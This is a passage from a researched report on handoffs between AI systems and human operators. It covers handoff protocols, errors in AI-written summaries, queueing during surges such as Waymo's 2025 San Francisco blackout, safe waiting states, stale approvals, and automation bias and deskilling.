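McCarthy, Motala and colleagues reviewed ten years of research in *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (2025). They have moderate confidence that I-PASS reduces errors and harm, and low confidence in SBAR, a simpler format that covers situation, background, assessment and recommendation. In one German trial they reviewed, doctors received an extended SBAR checklist on a tablet, with only brief instructions. The checklist didn't significantly change deaths, length of stay or readmissions to intensive care.

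I-PASS came with a two-hour workshop, practice sessions, and senior doctors who observed handoffs and gave feedback. Nobody has established how much of the benefit came from the form, so a company that adds five fields to its ticket system shouldn't expect a 30% reduction in harm. AHRQ PSNet's *Meta-analyses of the effects of standardized handoff protocols* (2017) warns that structured handoffs can take longer and still omit information.

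AI products most often lack the last step, in which the receiver repeats the case back. On a ward, the departing doctor can correct a misunderstanding, but an AI system that has misread the case might approve a restatement containing its own mistake. The customer or patient is better placed to check it. The operator can open with "You returned the boots within 30 days of getting them, and you want the money back. Is that right?"

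### What AI-written summaries leave out and make up

Most AI handoff notes are summaries by a language model, and recent medical studies suggest that omissions are at least as serious a problem as invented information. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 written comments on AI summaries of patients' records. Most of the feedback was positive, but the inaccuracies the physicians reported were more often missing or confusing information than invented information. The true share of omissions may be higher, because a reader who doesn't already know the case can't easily notice what is missing.

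Clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a physician and one by AI, without knowing which was which. According to *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, the AI summaries were less complete, more concise, and about as correct as the physicians'. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's. They rejected 3.1% of the AI summaries. At that rate, a service with 1,000 handoffs a week would send its staff about 30 summaries a week that a careful reader would reject.

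Spoken conversations are closer to what a support agent or nurse line handles. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* tested AI summaries of calls about patients with suspected heart attacks. Average scores were at least 4 out of 5 on every measure, and lowest for thoroughness and avoiding invented information, but the raters agreed with each other only slightly. In *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization*, AI summaries contained more invented information than human-written ones and were weak on patients' personal circumstances and values. A support summary with the same weakness would probably record the product and the fault but leave out what the customer wants.

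A team can check its own summaries by comparing a random sample with the full transcripts. It should count errors by type, as *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) did for 100 hospital visits. An overall quality score could hide a serious omission in an otherwise well-written summary.

### When the note passes on the AI's mistake

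A summary can also lead the operator to repeat the error that made the escalation necessary. In the chart-review study, one AI summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when the record listed it as "moderate". A physician who read only the summary would have had no reason to doubt the word and might have chosen unsuitable treatment. KC and Budathoki saw a similar problem in some of their runs, where the second model adopted the first one's interpretation and continued with an unproductive approach.

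In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) measured how much another agent's log helps or hurts a model that takes over a task. They did not test people. In each run, one model started a programming task and another took over partway through. They used a weaker and a stronger Claude model, and a weaker and a stronger GPT model. In the table, 0% means the pair did no better than the weaker model working alone, and 100% means it did as well as the stronger model alone.

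| What the second model received | Weaker to stronger, Claude | Weaker to stronger, GPT | Stronger to weaker, Claude | Stronger to weaker, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited files and full log | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Edited files and the first model's summary | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Edited files only | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

Stronger models did best when they started without the weaker model's log, but weaker models did worst without the log from a stronger one. The "tax" is the quality lost and the extra money spent when a stronger model continues from a full log. For the Claude pair, starting over would have solved 79% of tasks at an average cost of $0.90, compared with 69% at $1.61 for continuing from the log.

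KC and Budathoki found that the full log helped, but their models were closer in ability, so the first model's reasoning may have hindered the second model less. The kind of information in the log also matters. When Ganz and colleagues tested the GPT pair on web research, the stronger model recovered 96% of the difference even with the full log, perhaps because the log contained facts that the stronger model would have needed anyway.

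These results are a reason to separate what the system observed from what it concluded, though they don't show that a nurse or a developer would do better without the AI's reasoning. In KC and Budathoki's form, software fills in the facts first, such as which files changed and the result of the last test, and the model's interpretation follows. KC and Budathoki didn't test whether this order matters, but it at least lets an operator form a view before reading the AI's. Exact quotations also help, since a summary that quoted the heart scan would have shown the physician the word "moderate".

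For high-stakes cases, the software can hide the AI's recommendation until the operator has recorded their own. This takes extra time, so it suits decisions about surgery better than decisions about late parcels. A coding agent should also save a copy of the project before it starts work. The stronger models fell short even when they received only the edited files and no explanation, which suggests that unfinished work can itself be misleading.

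### A disputed refund, written up twice

Suppose a customer ordered boots for $140 on 2 November and posted them back on 5 December. The shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery. Its bot counts from the order date by mistake and refuses the refund. When the customer objects, the bot passes the case on with this note:

> The customer is upset about a declined $140 refund for boots. The return was three days late under our 30-day policy. I explained the policy and offered a 10% voucher. She has asked for a person. I recommend confirming the refusal.

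The note is short and fluent, but it presents the bot's mistake as a fact. The operator has no reason to check the dates and will probably refuse the refund again. A better note takes just over half a minute to read:

| Field | Entry | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Reply due | 6 p.m. today | Shows how urgent the case is |
| Decision needed | Refund $140, yes or no | Tells the operator what to look for |
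| Why a person | She disputes the refusal; the bot can't open courier records | Shows what the operator can do that the bot couldn't |
| Customer's goal | "I want the money back, not a voucher" | Prevents another unwanted offer |
| Records | Ordered 2 November. Return posted 5 December. No delivery date on file. Policy: 30 days from delivery | Lets the operator check the refusal |
| Customer's account | Boots arrived 9 November; she has a photo of the dated delivery slip | Keeps her claim separate from the company's records |
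| Already tried | Bot refused because the return came "33 days after order"; she declined a 10% voucher | Exposes the bot's calculation |
| Promised | An answer by 6 p.m.; nothing about money | Tells the operator what the company must honour |
| Not known | Delivery date. Ask the courier; failing that, use her photo | Gives the next step and a fallback |
| Bot's suggestion | Refuse the refund | Comes last, after the evidence |

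The bot is still wrong in the second note, but the operator can see that it counted from the order date while the policy counts from delivery. If the boots arrived on 9 November, the customer had until 9 December. Software should copy the dates, the policy and the bot's messages from the records, because a model that has misunderstood the case may also misreport it. The model can draft the goal and the open questions. Required fields would also catch gaps like those in the ImpasseBench tickets.

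### Giving the case back to the AI

After the operator approves the refund, the bot may take over again to answer questions about when the money will arrive. If the operator settled the matter by phone, the bot's last record of the case is its own refusal. It might then tell the customer that she isn't entitled to a refund.

Doctors have a similar problem when a night doctor returns patients to the day team. AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review for the US government's healthcare research agency, lists a form for this called ICATCH. The night doctor identifies the patient, describes the situation, says what they did overnight and what the day team still has to do, and confirms the handoff. The review found no evidence from more than one hospital that ICATCH improves safety, but its fields suit the return to an AI system:

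- what the person decided and why: "Refund approved; courier confirms delivery on 9 November"
- what they have already done: "$140 sent to her card at 4:40 p.m."
- what the system may do now: "Answer questions about payment; don't offer a voucher"
- when it must escalate again: "If the money hasn't arrived in five working days"

The reason for a decision is worth recording briefly, even when staff are busy. In Ganz and colleagues' experiment, weaker models that took over from stronger ones did much worse without the log. A person's note to a bot is only loosely comparable, but a bot that is given the operator's reason for approving a refund is less likely to contradict the decision. The software should also mark the earlier refusal as overruled, so that the bot doesn't find two conflicting answers in the record.

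The system can then give its own receiver's synthesis, such as "I'll tell her that $140 is on its way and that I can't change the amount." The operator can correct one sentence in seconds, and the case should stay with them until they approve it.

A coding agent also has to recheck the project before it continues, because the developer may have changed files while it waited. KC and Budathoki told their models to inspect the current files first, keep work that already met the request and avoid starting over without a clear reason.

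## Staffing the receiving end and choosing what happens while a case waits

A clear note shortens the time an operator spends on each case, but the case may first have to wait for an operator. As staff get busier, waits grow slowly at first and then very steeply.

### How waits grow

Call centres estimate waits with the Erlang C formula, named after Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish engineer who worked on telephone exchanges. It needs the number of staff, the average time per case and the number of cases an hour. The last two give the load *A*, which is how many people the work would keep busy on average. If 60 cases an hour take six minutes each, the load is 6. With *N* staff, the chance *C* that a new case finds everyone busy is:

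*C* = *X* / (*X* + 1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*^(*N*−1)/(*N*−1)!), where *X* = (*A*^*N*/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *A*)

The average wait is *C* times the time per case, divided by the spare capacity *N* − *A*. For eight staff and a load of 6, *C* is 0.36, so the average wait is 0.36 × 6 minutes / 2, or about 64 seconds. The table shows what happens when the same eight people get more cases.

| Cases an hour | Time staff are busy | Average wait | Cases that wait over five minutes |
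|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75% | 64 seconds | 7% |
| 70 | 88% | 4 minutes | 28% |
| 75 | 94% | 10 minutes | 53% |
| 78 | 98% | 28 minutes | 78% |
| 80 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |

Between the first row and the fourth, the number of cases rises by 30% and the average wait becomes about 26 times as long. At 78 cases an hour, a ninth member of staff would cut the wait from 28 minutes to 3. Idle time keeps waits short, so a manager who cut a post because staff were idle for a quarter of the day would make cases wait longer.

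These are long-run averages, and at 78 cases an hour the queue would take more than one shift to build up fully. The formula also assumes that nobody gives up waiting and that cases arrive independently of each other. If they do, 80 staff handling 600 cases an hour are each as busy as the staff in the first row, but the average wait is below one second because random peaks and troughs largely cancel out in a large team.

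Escalations from AI systems often violate the assumption of independence, because one cause can make many systems unsure at the same time. A failed payment service can stop every refund bot, and a faulty software update can break the tests of every coding agent that uses it. A large team then loses most of its advantage, and the problem can't be predicted from its usual short waits.

Suppose an outage raises arrivals from 60 to 240 an hour for 30 minutes. In that time 120 cases arrive and the eight staff finish 40, which leaves about 80 waiting. The last person to join the queue in that half hour waits an hour. Once arrivals return to normal, the staff reduce the backlog by only 20 cases an hour, so it takes four hours to clear.

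### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a surge like this on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars drive themselves but can ask for advice from a remote assistant, who doesn't steer. A car treats a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and sometimes asks an assistant to confirm that it can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced this check out of caution during its early deployment, and that the check had worked in smaller outages.

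In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) gives this timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights fail, and cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
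| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but those waiting for an answer stayed where they were, sometimes at the junction itself. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they couldn't proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and after the rest, someone retrieved it. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakenly reports the figure as more than 1,500 cars.

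The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The outage had therefore overloaded both the queue for the cars' requests and the queue for people trying to report that the cars were in the way.

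Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and took responsibility for the communication failures. But in its filing, it calls the outage a novel challenge and argues that the event raises no safety issue for the regulator to address. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble, which on Waymo's timeline would have been up to 55 minutes sooner. Mayor Daniel Lurie says he phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to leave the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

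The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would have. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering the car at the front first could have freed several behind it. Smith presents this as speculation, and Waymo hasn't released the data that would settle it. In early January the company declined to give the number of stops, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It disclosed that number three weeks later, but at the March hearing its representatives still wouldn't tell the city how long stalled cars had blocked traffic.

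An outside audit had not prevented any of this. A month before the outage, Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had reviewed its remote assistance programme, including a site visit of several days, and found that it followed industry best practice. Even well-trained assistants can still be too few for a city-wide blackout. Simulated emergencies would be a more direct test. According to Smart Cities Dive, Matthew Wansley, a law professor at the Cardozo School of Law, and a co-author proposed two months before the outage that regulators make robotaxi companies take part in them.

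Waymo has since added an alert that goes off when questions about dark signals suddenly increase. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes the company's director of product management as saying that cars in such a region don't need to contact an assistant at dark signals. One human decision replaces hundreds of identical ones. Telling the cars about the blackout is also better than simply having them take more risk. But if someone marks the wrong area, every car in it acts on the same mistake.

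The blackout fixes don't cover other causes of mass stoppages. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Presidio district, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Later that month, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

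### Whether 70 assistants are enough

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one assistant for about 43 cars. The ratio is hard to judge without knowing how often cars request help, which Waymo doesn't disclose.

If each answer took 30 seconds, which is an assumed figure, 70 assistants could give at most 8,400 answers an hour, or one per car every 21 minutes across 3,000 cars. In a blackout, 829 cars on the road at once would use nearly all of this capacity if each asked a question every six minutes, and a car in a dark city centre may reach several dead traffic lights in that time. A team that copes comfortably on a normal day can therefore be overwhelmed within minutes.

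The total of 70 also combines people who can do different things. It includes a specialist team for crashes and other incidents, and only this team can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). When a car has to be moved, only the size of that team matters. A support department has the same problem if 20 people can answer questions but only two can approve refunds, so it should work out the queue for each skill separately.

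Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies about their remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from his office, says all seven refused to disclose how often assistants step in. Only Waymo had assistants abroad. Half of its remote assistance workforce is in the Philippines and must hold a local driving licence, but not an American one. Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, to investigate the industry's practices, and he is working on legislation.

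Markey's office also criticises the companies' latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and assistant. Average one-way latency ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. Waymo's median is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The office cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote advice.

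For most requests, time spent in the queue matters far more than network delay. The extra tenth of a second it takes to reach the Philippines is less than a thousandth of a two-minute stop. Senator Markey asked how long it takes from a car's request until a person starts dealing with it, but the figures his office published are for network delay. Buyers of any AI system with human backup should ask the same question, and ask for the slowest cases on the busiest day as well as the average.

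### The school bus in Austin

A fast answer can still be wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

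In this case the system detected its uncertainty, stopped in a safe place and contacted a person, who then made the situation worse. Every company had assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office treats the incident as evidence against that claim and asks whether the human assistant had an American licence. The assistant was in Michigan, so the incident isn't evidence that staff abroad are less safe. The NTSB hasn't determined the cause, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take one to two years.

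One possible remedy is to require more evidence for leaving a safe state than for staying in it. If a car's cameras suggest that a bus has its stop arms out and one assistant says it doesn't, the car could stay stopped while a second assistant checks. The delay would be short, and traffic on that street should be standing still anyway. It could also help to ask "Should the car pass this bus?" instead of asking about the bus's signals, because that makes the consequence of a wrong answer clearer.

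The school bus problem goes beyond this incident. Most of the violations that NHTSA is examining happened after Waymo completed a software fix in November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In November 2026 the regulator opened a review of 2,895 cars to determine whether the fix was adequate. It is unclear how many of the violations involved a remote assistant.

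### When there are more cases than staff

A team can rank cases by how much harm waiting would do. In the example with 78 cases an hour, suppose one case in ten is urgent and goes to the front of the queue. Urgent cases then wait about 46 seconds on average instead of 28 minutes, and the others wait about 31 minutes instead of 28. Ranking therefore delays the other cases only slightly when few cases are urgent. It stops working when staff label half the queue urgent, or when the AI system that misjudged the case also sets its priority.

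People reporting harm need their own line, with staff who are never reassigned to the main queue. Since July 2026, California has required robotaxi companies to provide such a line, on which emergency crews can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. Hospitals and banks could reserve staff in the same way for nurses and fraud teams who need to stop an AI system quickly.

The system can also keep more cases by lowering its escalation threshold. In the earlier refund example, if the cost of delay rises from $10 to $40 a case, the best threshold falls from 0.86 to 0.71. Saketos and colleagues' queue-based rule makes this adjustment automatically. Keeping more cases may be acceptable for refunds but not for a possible heart attack, so a builder needs a list of cases that the system must always escalate, however long the queue. Someone should also get an alert whenever the threshold falls.

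When cases share a cause, answering them one by one wastes most of the effort. If 80 customers are asking why a payment failed, one person can confirm the outage and approve a message to all of them. The software has to group similar requests and show staff how many there are. The pattern is hard to see in a list sorted only by arrival time, and each operator may spend six minutes finding the same fault.

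A company can reduce the number of new cases by limiting its service, such as by pausing new coding jobs, switching off one type of transaction or no longer accepting rides. In the surge example, halving the normal inflow to 30 cases an hour would clear the backlog of 80 in about an hour and a half instead of four hours. However, a service may need help to shut down. Waymo's cars still had to get through dark junctions to reach a depot, and when they hesitated, they added to the questions its assistants had to answer.

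Four reserve staff who start an hour after the surge ends would clear the same backlog in two hours, but they would be too late to help with cases that arrived during the surge and couldn't wait. Waymo told the city that it can add assistants to meet demand, but it gave no numbers. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) cites the engineering professor Missy Cummings, who argues that the outage shows a need to regulate how companies use remote operations.

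A team should decide in advance what triggers each measure, since the people on duty will be too busy to debate it. It might start grouping requests when arrivals reach twice the normal rate, call in reserves when urgent cases wait over two minutes, and pause new work if that wait reaches five minutes. The right thresholds depend on how long a case can safely wait.

### What the system does while it waits

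Even a well-staffed team will sometimes be late, so the system needs a safe waiting state. There are four basic choices.

| While it waits, the system | This works if | It does harm if |
|---|---|---|
| Holds everything as it is | Nothing around it depends on its next step | It is in the way, or the problem gets worse with time |
| Continues only with reversible steps | Those steps are useful whatever the answer is | Others act on provisional work as if it were final |
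| Undoes what it has started | The earlier state is still valid | People have already relied on the change |
| Takes the cautious outcome | One outcome is clearly less harmful | Many cautious outcomes overload another service |

Holding a case can cause harm, although builders tend to treat it as the safe choice because the system isn't doing anything. The San Francisco cars are the clearest example. A car waiting at the kerb inconveniences its passenger, but in a junction it can hold up an ambulance.

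Other companies describe a better waiting state. The truck company Aurora requires that an unanswered request for help not affect the truck's safety. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the example of a truck that pulls off the freeway if no one responds. Level 3 cars similarly stop themselves if their driver fails to take over. Markey's office objects that pulling over also assumes the vehicle can find a safe place without help, which it may not be able to do.

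Smith wants the industry's definition of a "minimal risk condition", the stable state that a car must be able to reach by itself, to include a minimum standard. A Level 4 car has to manage without a person taking over. Smith says a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for advice, in a way a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at Level 3. The label matters to regulators and buyers because a system that needs a prompt answer to stay safe also needs enough staff to provide one.

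For patients, waiting quietly can be the most dangerous option. Suppose a chatbot refers someone with chest pain to a nurse when the nurses are as busy as in the third row of the first table, where more than half of callers wait over five minutes. The chatbot should advise calling an ambulance at once, without waiting for the nurse to confirm. For a less clear danger, such as a fever that isn't responding to medicine, it can hold the patient's place in the queue, ask at intervals whether the symptoms have changed, and tell the patient where to go if no nurse has called by a stated time. Sending everyone in the queue to hospital would only move the overload to the emergency department.

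An agent that pauses partway through a database change can disrupt the programs that use the database. Suppose a coding agent is moving customer records from an old table to a new one and stops halfway to ask about a duplicate. The company's website may find only half of its customers in either table. If the agent has locked the records to protect them, other programs may stall until someone answers. The agent can avoid both problems by checking for duplicates and asking about them before it moves anything. If it has already started, it can undo the whole change as long as the database treats it as a single transaction. But once the new table contains customers' orders, undoing the move could lose them, so it is safer for the agent to continue until the data is consistent and then ask.

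The safe state to wait in can change during a single task. The builder has to mark the points where the system can stop without harm and have it ask the operator at one of them. If a question arises between two of these points, the system should continue to the next or return to the last, whichever does less damage.

### Time limits and stale approvals

Every request needs a deadline, after which the system stops waiting and alerts a second person, moves to a safer state or closes the case with the cautious outcome. The system should never treat silence as permission for an action that nobody can undo. The deadline has to leave time for the fallback. If a patient must reach a hospital within an hour and the journey takes 40 minutes, the chatbot has to stop waiting for a nurse to respond after 20 minutes at most, and preferably much sooner.

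Requests can also go out of date. If the dark traffic light comes back on while a car is waiting for an answer, its request should leave the queue. Otherwise staff spend time on problems that no longer exist while newer ones wait. This makes the backlog longer during a surge, because more requests expire unread when staff answer more slowly.

Stale approvals are more dangerous, because the system may act on them. Suppose a coding agent finds 40 unused accounts at 5 p.m. and asks for permission to delete them. By the time the developer approves the request at 9 the next morning, three of the accounts are in use again, so they no longer fit the description the developer approved.

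The software can prevent this by storing the facts that the approval depends on, such as the list of accounts and when each was last used. It compares them with the current facts immediately before acting. If any of them have changed, it cancels the approval and asks again, showing the developer only the difference. The check and the deletion should happen in one step, so that nothing can change between them. Each approval should also work only once. Otherwise, an agent that repeats a failed command may reuse permission given for a different situation.

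An expiry time gives further protection against changes that the software can't detect. It should reflect how quickly the facts change. Advice to a moving car may be useless after a second or two, whereas approval of a refund can remain valid for days if the order and the amount stay the same. Very short limits add to the work of already busy staff, who must review another request each time an approval expires.

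Robotaxi companies say their cars make such checks. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance based on stale information if that guidance conflicted with reality or presented a safety risk. May Mobility wrote to Markey that its driving system must validate each suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it if road conditions require. A check for changes would not have caught the error in the Austin incident, because the bus had its stop arms out both when the Waymo car stopped and when it drove on. The human's answer was wrong from the start, and the car would have had to rely on its own cameras instead.

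## Keeping people able to take over

A quick answer from an operator is of little use if the operator can no longer judge the case well. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation itself can cause this. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to an operator, who mostly watches and takes over when something goes wrong. The operator's skill and knowledge fade without regular use, but taking over usually requires more skill than normal operation because the process is already misbehaving.

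Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, but the same thing can happen at a support desk. A bot that settles simple refunds leaves new staff with the disputed ones, without the easier cases they used to learn the rules from. She also warned that early automated plants depended on operators who had learned by running them by hand, a chance later generations wouldn't get. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because they give people the least practice.

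A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments supports part of this argument. The more of a task was automated, the better people and machine performed together while the automation worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1). When the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, they performed worse the more of it had been automated (−0.34), although only about half of the experiments measured this. The harm was most likely when the automation chose actions as well as analysing information, which is another reason to put the AI's recommendation after the evidence in a handoff note.

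Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. They disagree about whether it holds in realistic work. Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) tested expert operators in a full-scope simulator and reported no such trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment did not properly test the effect.

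### Four ways a capable person can fail

Poor performance after a handoff can have at least four causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Cause | How to recognise it | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Attention fades | Misses increase during a long watch | Alarms and shorter watches |
| Errors are rare | Misses increase as the AI improves | Planted errors, or a lower bar for raising doubts |
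| The person accepts the AI's answer | People do worse with wrong advice than with none | Judging the case before seeing the advice |
| Skill has faded | People do badly even when rested and working alone | Practice |

Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display on which little happened for more than about half an hour. She concluded that an alarm has to monitor the display instead. An escalation is this kind of alarm, but it leaves nobody to notice the cases that the system fails to escalate. Making people keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without taking them in. The half-hour limit comes from laboratory tasks, so it is only a rough guide for someone supervising a chatbot.

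People miss more targets when targets are rare, even in short sessions. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. After many images without a target, people stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one.

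Asking reviewers to raise doubts more readily can offset this, but it also makes them wrongly flag more good work. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model a reviewer who catches 21.5% of errors while wrongly flagging 5% of good work. If the same reviewer flags 20% of good work, they catch 50.6% of errors with no gain in skill. In 10,000 cases with 100 errors, the reviewer would catch 29 more errors and raise 1,485 more false flags, or about 51 false flags for each extra error caught.

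Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment on it by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. The size of the effect in a clinic is unknown, because real systems err far less often and no patient was at risk in the experiment.

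A missing alert can mislead people too. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers looked at cancers that an AI had failed to mark. Their median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. A reviewer who sees no alert from the system may likewise look less carefully, which makes missed escalations harder to catch.

General training on AI's weaknesses does not reliably protect people from wrong advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice made 44 physicians' reasoning less accurate, even though all of them had completed a 20-hour AI course. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. In a different experiment, wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert. A second reviewer should therefore judge the case before learning what the first one decided.

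### Whether endoscopists lost skill

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen and switched it on or off according to the date.

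The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections to this observational study. The patients differed between the two periods, and nobody reported how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of advanced adenomas, which matter most, did not fall. Budzyń and colleagues add that Poland suspended a screening programme during the study, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first.

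Detection was also fairly low with the AI switched on, at 25.3%. The difference from the earlier 28.4% could be chance, but we would also expect it if different patients or busier doctors had reduced detection in both groups. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that earlier trials may have exaggerated the AI's benefit because doctors in the comparison group had already become worse at working without it.

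Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill in a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Three of the six improved and three got worse. The trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss, since its margin of error includes a fall to about 23%.

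Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after taking the AI away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any effect may therefore be temporary. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI. That seems more plausible than doctors with an average of 27 years' experience losing their skills within three months. Extra practice would not necessarily fix the problem, since the Polish doctors already did nearly half of their examinations without AI.

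### Learning the work in the first place

Using AI may also keep people from developing these skills in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and gave half of them an AI assistant. All of them then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for the others, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the gap was largest on questions about debugging, a skill developers need when a coding agent gets stuck.

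How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Developers who asked for explanations or worked to understand the code averaged between 65% and 86%, depending on their approach, while those who relied on the AI to write or fix code averaged between 24% and 39%. The groups were small, and because developers chose their own approach, the more capable ones may simply have asked better questions.

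Larger experiments show a similar split. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues removed an AI assistant without warning after about ten minutes of fraction problems. In the better controlled of two such experiments, people who had used the assistant solved 71% of the remaining problems, compared with 77% for the control group. Among the assistant's users, those who had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The participants were online volunteers with no reason to care about fractions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) also cites a trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes that found the opposite result, with access to an assistant raising later unaided scores. The gains lasted when people had used it to explain concepts and disappeared when they had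 used it to write text.

A manager can't tell from people's daily output with AI whether they could still do the work without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people's scores on logic puzzles solved with AI help overestimated how well they did once the help was gone. A company that relies on its developers or nurses as a fallback has to test them without the AI.

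### When only the hard cases are left

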